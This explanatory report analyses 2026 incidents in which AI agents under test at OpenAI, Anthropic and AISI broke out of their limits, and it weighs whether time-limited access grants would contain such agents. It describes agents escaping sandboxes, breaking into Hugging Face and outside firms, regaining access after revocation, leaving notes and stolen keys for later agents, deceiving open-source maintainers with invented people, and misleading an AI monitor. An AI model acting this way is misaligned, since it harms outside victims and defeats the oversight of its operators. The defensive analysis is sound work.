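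Meanwhile, developers' policies have given replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated it as one of the abilities that would trigger ASL-3 safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 to a trigger for further checks, and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model. The ability still improved during this period, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached its 81%.

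The shop's database server almost certainly lacks the chips to run a large model. If the agent left something behind there, a second administrator account would be far easier to create and maintain than a copy of itself.

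## What did the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, and spent about two and a half days inside its systems. OpenAI had revoked its test agents' credentials on 5 July, after some of them took over one of OpenAI's internal services. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

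OpenAI meant these tests to run without internet access, so the agents had no approved access window. But after they got back online, more than 11 days passed before OpenAI began to stop the tests. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much harm an agent would do with half an hour of approved access. It is better evidence of whether agents can regain access after it is withdrawn, and of what one agent can leave behind for the next.

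### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. In each task, the agent has to use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber work to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped their isolation by exploiting flaws in OpenAI's research systems.

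The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR produced with the research organisation Redwood Research. It estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network.

Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool the test's scoring program. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the intrusion. They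 could have submitted their flags before it began and received full marks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training first use an OpenAI service to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to that service |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the tests, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
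| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

### How quickly the agents moved

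Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording about the duration. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent the first two outside Hugging Face, setting up a base on a third party's system.

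The agents were busiest on 11 July, the day they got in. They took 7,677 actions that day, an average of one every 11 seconds, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the campaign's actions failed. The total is a minimum, because Hugging Face reconstructed it from the logs it could retrieve from the agents' outside base.

According to a technical report by OpenAI, a Hugging Face server first returned confidential data to an agent at 04:38 on 11 July. At 16:07, an agent first ran its own command on a worker, one of the programs that process datasets for the website. By 17:58, agents were running commands on several workers. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters (groups of computers managed together).

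The agents took nearly two hours to spread from the first worker to others, while the criminals in CrowdStrike's data took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine. The comparison is rough, because Hugging Face's workers are near-copies of each other rather than separate office computers, but it suggests that the agents were not unusually fast at this stage. A half-hour limit that started with the first command would have expired before they reached a second worker, but no such limit was in place because nobody had granted the access.

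METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated through an improvised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. These counts are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so they relied heavily on AI for the analysis. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two under investigation, and they caught it making errors.

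### What the agents reached and what they left alone

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. They reached much less customer content. Hugging Face identified five datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym, and some technical records of searches.

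One of the private files they took was 731 megabytes. Copying it would have taken just under ten minutes even at the earlier example's limit of 10 megabits per second.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site). An altered model could have harmed anyone who downloaded it. The company also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. The agents did modify one private code repository on 13 July, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

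The agents had enough access to do much more damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds with far less access. The harm at Hugging Face was therefore modest largely because of what these agents were trying to do, and an agent with a different aim might have done much more harm in the same 13 hours.

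Outside Hugging Face, the agents used one account on each of four services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read data from the other two. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. The company cut the agents off about two and a half days after they got in, much sooner than Mandiant's median of 14 days to detection. But the agents had needed less than a quarter of that two and a half days to gain administrative access. The break-in happened over a weekend, and one of Hugging Face's fixes was to make sure a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

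OpenAI was slower, although it had more warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and agents entered Hugging Face two weeks later.

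When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and it found Hugging Face credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week before OpenAI learned that they were responsible.

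The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. That delay was long enough for eleven of the shop's half-hour windows. During it, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of one of the machines running OpenAI's internal service, and created a new administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

### OpenAI withdrew access, and the agents regained it

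On 5 July, OpenAI revoked credentials and took the compromised service offline. It replaced the service with a rebuilt one, which came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. These measures seemed to work at first, as three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed later on 6 July. But at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached a public website. On 13 July, agents regained administrator access to the service through a previously unknown flaw.

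The agents could still find flaws after their permission was revoked. The same thing happened on a smaller scale inside Hugging Face, where, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path.

Hugging Face had more success when it cut off access completely on 13 July. METR found that agents noticed their credentials had stopped working, and that one attributed the failure to an overloaded service and decided to wait. There is no sign that any of them got back in. This was a fairly easy test of revocation, though, because the agents that had organised the attack had stopped running a day and a half earlier.

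The case is also a good argument for credentials that expire. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and all of them still worked. If they had expired half an hour after their owners created them, they would probably have been useless by then. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends short-lived credentials, along with least privilege and closer monitoring of the accounts that programs use.

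An agent can obtain a credential that outlasts its task. On 9 July, agents got year-long tokens for OpenAI's internal service. The tokens did not give the agents administrator access, and later attempts to use them to gain it failed.

### What earlier agents left for later ones

About ten hours after an agent started the main message board, a new agent arrived with the same task. Because the new agent had a much larger token budget, the first agent sent it a file of notes and let it take over. METR found that the second agent later organised hundreds of others. Ending the first agent's run after the handover would have achieved little, because the second agent already had its work.

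An even clearer example came on 19 July. Agents using a different research model, in a separate test, found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the internal service readable by anyone on the network. The material included a protected copy of the key that signs the service's credentials, along with what they needed to unlock it. Earlier agents had stolen this key on 13 July. The new agents used the key to make themselves an administrator credential, so they began with access that others had worked for days to obtain.

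As with the stolen Microsoft key, cancelling one credential would not have helped while somebody could make another. In OpenAI's case, agents could use the key even if other agents had stolen it.

Deleting what agents leave behind may not be enough either. The rebuild on 6 July erased an earlier message board, but agents had set up another by 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the first board. OpenAI thinks the training rewarded some unauthorised communication, which probably made the model more likely to try it again. If so, that tendency survived the rebuild in the model's weights, where no search of the service could have found it.

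### How short runs added up to a long operation

Hugging Face described the intruder as working through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", but METR found that many of the agents themselves ran for days. When a sandbox reset, the agent inside it lost its recent memory, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board, so agents could recover their own work and continue each other's.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. Recorded actions fell by about half, from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. The remaining agents continued the operation for almost 37 hours without the coordinators. They downloaded the 731-megabyte file on 12 July and took source code early on 13 July.

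A time limit on each agent therefore doesn't limit how long a group can work if its members can leave notes for each other. The campaign lasted four and a half days. In principle, about 216 agents working in turn for half an hour each could have covered the same time, although each would have spent part of its window reading what the others had written.

The agent could connect the shop's two repairs a month in the same way. If it can save notes in the database during the first repair and read them during the second, it can continue a task it had no time to finish. It would have to start again if the shop found and deleted all of those notes between repairs.

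Messages also affected what agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

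### The clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created on OpenAI's systems. The shop in the running example has only one such account to find. OpenAI also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and shut down six programs they had started. It erased and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised, and started to rebuild the whole affected cluster, along with its database and storage.

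Finding every copy of the research model took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It also stopped training the model and others derived from it. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also suspended some of its other training. On 26 August, six weeks after the intrusion ended, its largest planned run of one type of training was still on hold.

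Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised its users to do the same. Commercial AI models refused to help with much of the investigation because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers. With that model, it analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

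### How unusual the conditions were

Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs may be impossible to exploit in the intended way. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

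OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than customers can use. It launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Few companies would combine all of these conditions by accident, but a criminal could set them up deliberately.

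The missing safeguards probably made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them during ExploitGym. This is the company's own estimate, and it doesn't rule out another intrusion. If 700 agents would join an attack without these safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, though they would have much less help from each other.

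The shop has one agent, ordinary safeguards and a half-hour repair, so harm on this scale is very unlikely. The shop would come closest to OpenAI's situation if the agent could not repair a database fault with the role it had been given. The agent might then stop and report the problem, or look for access that nobody had approved.

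## What happened in the shorter incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute?

Agents that Anthropic was testing broke into real organisations' systems in seven runs between January and July 2026. In the last week of July, agents at AISI took 19 unapproved actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Several of these agents could not finish their task with the access they had, so they looked elsewhere for a way to finish it.

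These agents did much less damage than the ones that entered Hugging Face. Each run had a definite start and end, so the cases are easier to compare with a brief window of elevated access.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic checked whether its own agents had done anything similar. It began reading transcripts on 23 July 2026, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which an agent could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations.

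In each test, the agent had to retrieve a flag from another machine in a fictional scenario, much as in ExploitGym. Anthropic told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The agents could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of anything. Anthropic had also turned off the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, but the models kept their usual safety training.

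The earliest of these runs date from April, so at least 12 weeks passed before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything either.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found some that the July search had missed, including one from January in which an agent had broken into a fourth organisation's system. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious, but found nothing else as severe. It published these results on 9 September. The seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so the shortest was about 20 times as long as the shop's half-hour access window.

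### A package that was public for less than an hour

Anthropic is most worried by an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public website from which most people install Python software. The agent was trying to get a machine in its fictional scenario to install the package, but real machines installed it instead.

The agent took 1,881 actions during the run. It reached the internet at about the 30th action, settled on its plan by about the 70th, and published the package at around the 1,400th. It spent most of the time between settling on the plan and publishing the package trying to register an account. If the actions were evenly spaced, it published the package between 7 and 25 hours after the start. A half-hour limit on the whole run would have prevented publication.

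PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package less than an hour after it was published, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for harmful code. This probably limited the damage, because if ordinary developers had installed the package, it could have reached their employers' systems and customers.

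One company's scanner exposed its own credentials when it ran the package. The agent used them to get into that company's live database. The agent didn't know the company existed when it published the package. Removing the package didn't cancel the credentials the agent already had.

The session's time limit stopped the agent while it was preparing another harmful package, but too late to protect the security company.

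### Three more break-ins

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the seven runs, all against the same company. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, it spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target, a fictional company, without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, and about 45 actions later it had downloaded the email addresses of all that company's users. At an even pace, those 45 actions would have taken between 13 and 44 minutes, so the theft might have fitted inside one of the shop's windows of elevated access.

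The agent went on to read users' chat histories and delete an account, and it stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. Across the four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real but never stopped for that reason. It also found odd user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

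In another incident, a time limit contributed to the problem. An internal research model was working on a target machine that the test's designers had set to run for only 24 hours. When the machine shut down on schedule, the model searched for it and ended up on the internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and got into one company's system, where it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling it remotely. The model later recognised the company's name, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

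The model may have stopped by luck. Anthropic restarted it many times from the moment when it recognised the company, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it tended to repeat its earlier decision to continue, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

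The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that did try to give up. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible, and used a command to end the task. The command didn't work because of an error in Anthropic's test software. The agent tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, changed the machine's settings to make it easier to get into, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent used up its token budget.

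Both agents kept going after they had lost the means to do their job. The shop's agent could be in the same position if its access expired halfway through a repair, because it would lose its administrator rights but still have an unfinished task and whatever other access it could find. Giving an agent an easy way to give up seems to help. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that let it abandon a broken task without penalty, the model abandoned the task every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

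### AISI's test in late July

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

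Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to add harmful code to a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited what it had posted earlier to make it look harmless.

The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code only inside an isolated environment. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of its attempts to finish the task.

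Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. This incident involved only a few agents, compared with the hundreds that had shared a message board at Hugging Face, but the agent's work still outlasted its run.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes and found the harmful code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. But the first of the 19 actions may have happened up to three days before the alert. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching this test as it ran.

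AISI has found no real-world harm from the 19 actions, though a few had limited effects. It warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. The agents did not break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, disclosed in October, in which Claude models ran commands on outside servers, accessed data that required a fee or a token, got around limits on their own browsing tool, and submitted forms they should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

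In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

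The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The model probably filled in the form in a few seconds, so no practical time limit would have prevented it. The harm could have been far out of proportion to the effort if detectives had spent days following up the tip or had told the victim's family about a new witness.

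### How long each case took to notice

| Case | Length of access | Time to detection | Time to containment | Outsiders affected | What stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful package (Mythos 5) | Package public for under an hour, during a run of 10 to 34 hours | Under an hour for PyPI, up to 16 weeks for Anthropic | Under an hour for the package | 15 systems, including one whose owner also had its database entered | PyPI removed the package, and the session later timed out |
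| Company database (Opus 4.7) | Four runs of 10 to 34 hours | Up to 16 weeks | Runs ended before detection | One company and several hundred rows of data | The company's system stopped responding |
| Company system (research model) | One run of 10 to 34 hours | Up to 16 weeks | Run ended before detection | One company | The model judged the target real |
| Outsider's machine (early Opus 4.6) | One run of 10 to 34 hours | Six to eight months | Run ended before detection | One organisation and one person's private information | The token budget ran out |
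| AISI's test | Ten runs over up to three days | Up to three days | Within an hour of the alert | Open-source maintainers and other people the agents contacted | People refused or isolated the code, and AISI ended the runs |
| False police tip (Haiku 4.5) | One form | Police learned after 81 days | Marked as spam, so nobody acted on it | Philadelphia police | Spam marking |

The organisation running the agents stopped the harm in only one of the six cases, the one at AISI. In the others, the harm ended because of an outsider's defences, a limit on the run, a system that stopped responding, or the model's own decision. The long delays came before AISI and Anthropic knew there was a problem, and both acted within hours once they did.

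Anthropic's agents were no longer active when Anthropic discovered what they had done, so the delay didn't give them more time to act. But it left the victims exposed, because they had no reason to change the credentials the agents had copied or, in the January incident, to correct the machine's altered settings.

Anthropic might not have caught everything even if it had read the transcripts sooner. When it later ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. The agent's written reasoning had led the monitor, also an AI model, to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

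### Operational failure or alignment failure?

Anthropic changed its explanation over the summer. On 30 July, it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, so they arguably had good reason to think that everything they found was part of the exercise. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as both a failure of operational security and evidence of two alignment problems.

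The September report calls these biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on a narrow task even when doing so might hurt someone. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Experiments with Mythos 5 contributed to this change. During the original run, the model clearly treated what it saw as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed the same material, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, and they judged 79% of it to have come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but usually failed to do so during the task.

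Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned that the internet might be real in 88% of these replays, compared with about 11% before, but it went ahead with publishing about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing there, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

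Reminders of the task's limits worked best when they were recent. The model stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic added a reminder immediately before a harmful step, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent on a long job may therefore give less weight to a rule it read at the start, although this experiment began from points where the model was already misbehaving.

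When asked during the run whether it was authorised to use the real company's system, Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. When Anthropic added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model acted against the company fell from 69% to about 23%. An explicit ban in the model's instructions reduced it to zero.

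Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 scenario to see how other models would behave. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

These rates are probably higher than a normal test would produce, because this test used another AI model to try to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also treated at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct in this case. The differences between models are more informative than the rates.

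Outside commentators emphasise different parts of this evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that Anthropic had misinformed the models and that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out". *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) gives more weight to the flawed reasoning and the harmful actions it led to.

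Both are partly right. Anthropic's agents could not have harmed anyone outside the test if the connection had been closed. But a bad configuration can't explain why, in the same scenario, one model misbehaved in 82% of runs and another in 12%, or what happened at AISI, where the internet access was deliberate. Mistakes in some of AISI's task instructions led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is still unsure when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

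Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. These cases involved ordinary websites and forms as well as hacking exercises, so the tendency also appears in agents that weren't told to attack anything.

### How rare were the harmful runs?

About one in 23,500 of Anthropic's runs was harmful (6 of 141,006), compared with about one in 12 of AISI's (10 of 122). A shop with two repairs a month would have a harmful one about every 980 years at Anthropic's rate and about twice a year at AISI's.

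Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI counted any action outside the test's limits, including failed attempts. Anthropic's total number of runs probably includes many in which no connection was open or the agent never found one, whereas every agent in AISI's test had internet access. AISI's task was also very difficult, and more than a third of its runs used Mythos 5, the worst performer in Anthropic's later tests.

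Both groups had also removed safeguards that customers normally have. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July almost immediately, because the agents' instructions described an attack. A request to repair a database would not set off such a filter. The shop would need a safeguard that responds to the agent's actions, and even then a filter designed to catch hacking might not flag an administrator deleting a table.

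## Do time-limited grants contain a capable agent?

Suppose the shop grows, and its agent needs administrator rights for an hour on each of 250 working days. With just-in-time access, those rights exist for 250 hours a year instead of 8,760, a cut of 97%. This reduces the risk from a thief who tries a stolen credential at a random moment by about as much. But an agent that misuses its own access still has 250 opportunities a year, and it may need only a few minutes of one.

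### Why security agencies and developers recommend time limits

Organisations often lose control of credentials, or forget to cancel them. In August 2025, intruders used stolen tokens to access the data of more than 700 organisations that used Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for marketing. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, explains that many of the tokens were months old but still worked, so the connected services treated the intruders' requests as legitimate. If the tokens had expired after an hour, the stolen copies would soon have stopped working. But the intruders had also got into Drift's cloud environment, so they might have been able to collect new ones.

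Many of the tools that agents use have the same weakness. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to tools and data. The analysis found that 53% of them rely on fixed keys or long-lived personal tokens. A separate survey of GitHub, where programmers publish code, found 24,008 secret credentials in configuration files for such servers, and 2,117 of them still worked.

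Expiry also removes permissions that everyone has forgotten. Kolhe cites an estimate from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they're no longer needed. The estimate is second-hand, and Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the argument for expiry doesn't depend on the exact number.

Each new grant also gives the organisation a chance to reconsider. Badman and Kosinski point out that separate, time-stamped grants leave a record of who held which permission, on which system and for how long.

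The reviews become harder to sustain as the number of agents grows. One agent makes 250 requests a year, or about one each working day, which a person can easily read. A hundred agents would make 25,000, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 800 hours, so the organisation would probably approve most of them automatically.

In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using just-in-time credentials for privileged or high-impact actions and replacing permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job is complete. Microsoft recommends that an agent return to a minimal role after each task, and warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

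*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations tend to grant too much access when they set it up beforehand, because agents in particular often don't know in advance which tools or data a task will require. It recommends checking each specific action the agent proposes, and only then issuing the authority for that action. This is much stricter than giving the agent an administrator role for an hour.

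### What a time limit leaves open

An agent with a five-minute administrator credential can delete the same tables as an agent with a year-long one, because expiry limits when the agent can act without reducing its permissions during that time.

Very short limits also cause problems. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes experiments with shorter-lived tokens, which made services less reliable "without eliminating risks". For the shop, a 30-minute limit could cut off a 40-minute repair and leave the database half changed. After that, staff would probably ask for a two-hour limit the next time.

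The 97% cut also overstates the protection against the agent itself, because it counts hours when the agent is idle and makes no mistakes. If the agent works eight hours a day for 250 days a year, the time limit removes its administrator rights for 1,750 of its 2,000 working hours, or 87.5%. This is a substantial benefit, but in the other 250 hours the agent has the same rights as it would under standing access.

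If each grant carries the same independent chance of misuse, then:

chance of at least one misuse = 1 − (1 − chance per grant)^(number of grants)

If each of the shop's 250 one-hour grants a year carries a one-in-1,000 chance of misuse, the shop has a 22% chance of at least one misuse in a year. Shortening every grant to five minutes would reduce the total time from 250 hours to about 21, but the chance would still be 22% if the misuse takes only a few seconds. Halving the number of grants to 125 would lower it to 12%, provided that the risk per grant doesn't grow with the grant's length. The one-in-1,000 figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured the rate for ordinary agents doing this kind of work.

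Parallel agents weaken the limit further:

agent-hours = number of agents × hours per grant × number of grants

If 100 agents each receive a one-hour grant at the same time, they get 100 agent-hours of access in one hour. Repeated once a day for 250 days, these grants total 25,000 agent-hours, almost three times what a single agent with standing access would have in a year. The extra agents make little difference, though, to a deletion that takes one agent nine seconds.

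### Why access can outlast the window

The shop may also be wrong about when the hour ends. Five common causes can make the effective window longer than the intended one:

| Cause | Typical extra time | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token | Up to an hour, or 28 hours in some systems | Make the token expire no later than the grant |
| Cached permission or open session | Until the program checks again | Check permission on every request |
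| Slow spread of a revocation | About 30 seconds to 15 minutes, or up to a day for some changes | Prepare and automate an explicit cut-off |
| Automatic renewal | Unlimited unless the organisation sets a maximum | Cap the total time and require a new approval |
| Job already started | Until the job finishes | Check the approval again when the job makes a change |

A self-contained token carries its holder's permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's signature. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a service can check all three without contacting the issuer again. A service that relies only on the token will therefore accept it until it expires, even if the issuer has since withdrawn the holder's access. If an agent receives a one-hour token 29 minutes into a 30-minute grant, it can keep using such a service until minute 89, almost three times as long as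 the grant was meant to last.

Microsoft's tokens last an hour by default. Its continuous access evaluation, which follows an OpenID Foundation standard, lets the issuer tell a service to reject a token before it expires. Microsoft considers this safe enough to let such tokens last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives the normal lifetime as 60 to 90 minutes and cautions that a longer one isn't necessarily good.

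The early rejection usually happens almost at once, but it can take up to 15 minutes. Microsoft's list of triggers for it includes a disabled account, a changed password and an administrator's explicit revocation, but not the end of a temporary role. A change to group membership can take up to a day to reach every service, so an organisation that elevates an agent by adding it to a group for an hour should revoke the agent's sessions as well as removing it from the group. The first version of the system mainly covers Microsoft's own email, chat and document services, so it wouldn't protect the shop's database.

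Temporary security credentials on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Credentials for temporary roles last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. Temporary credentials "cannot be revoked" once issued, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, but AWS checks their permissions every time someone uses them. An administrator can therefore make a credential useless by adding a rule that denies it all access.

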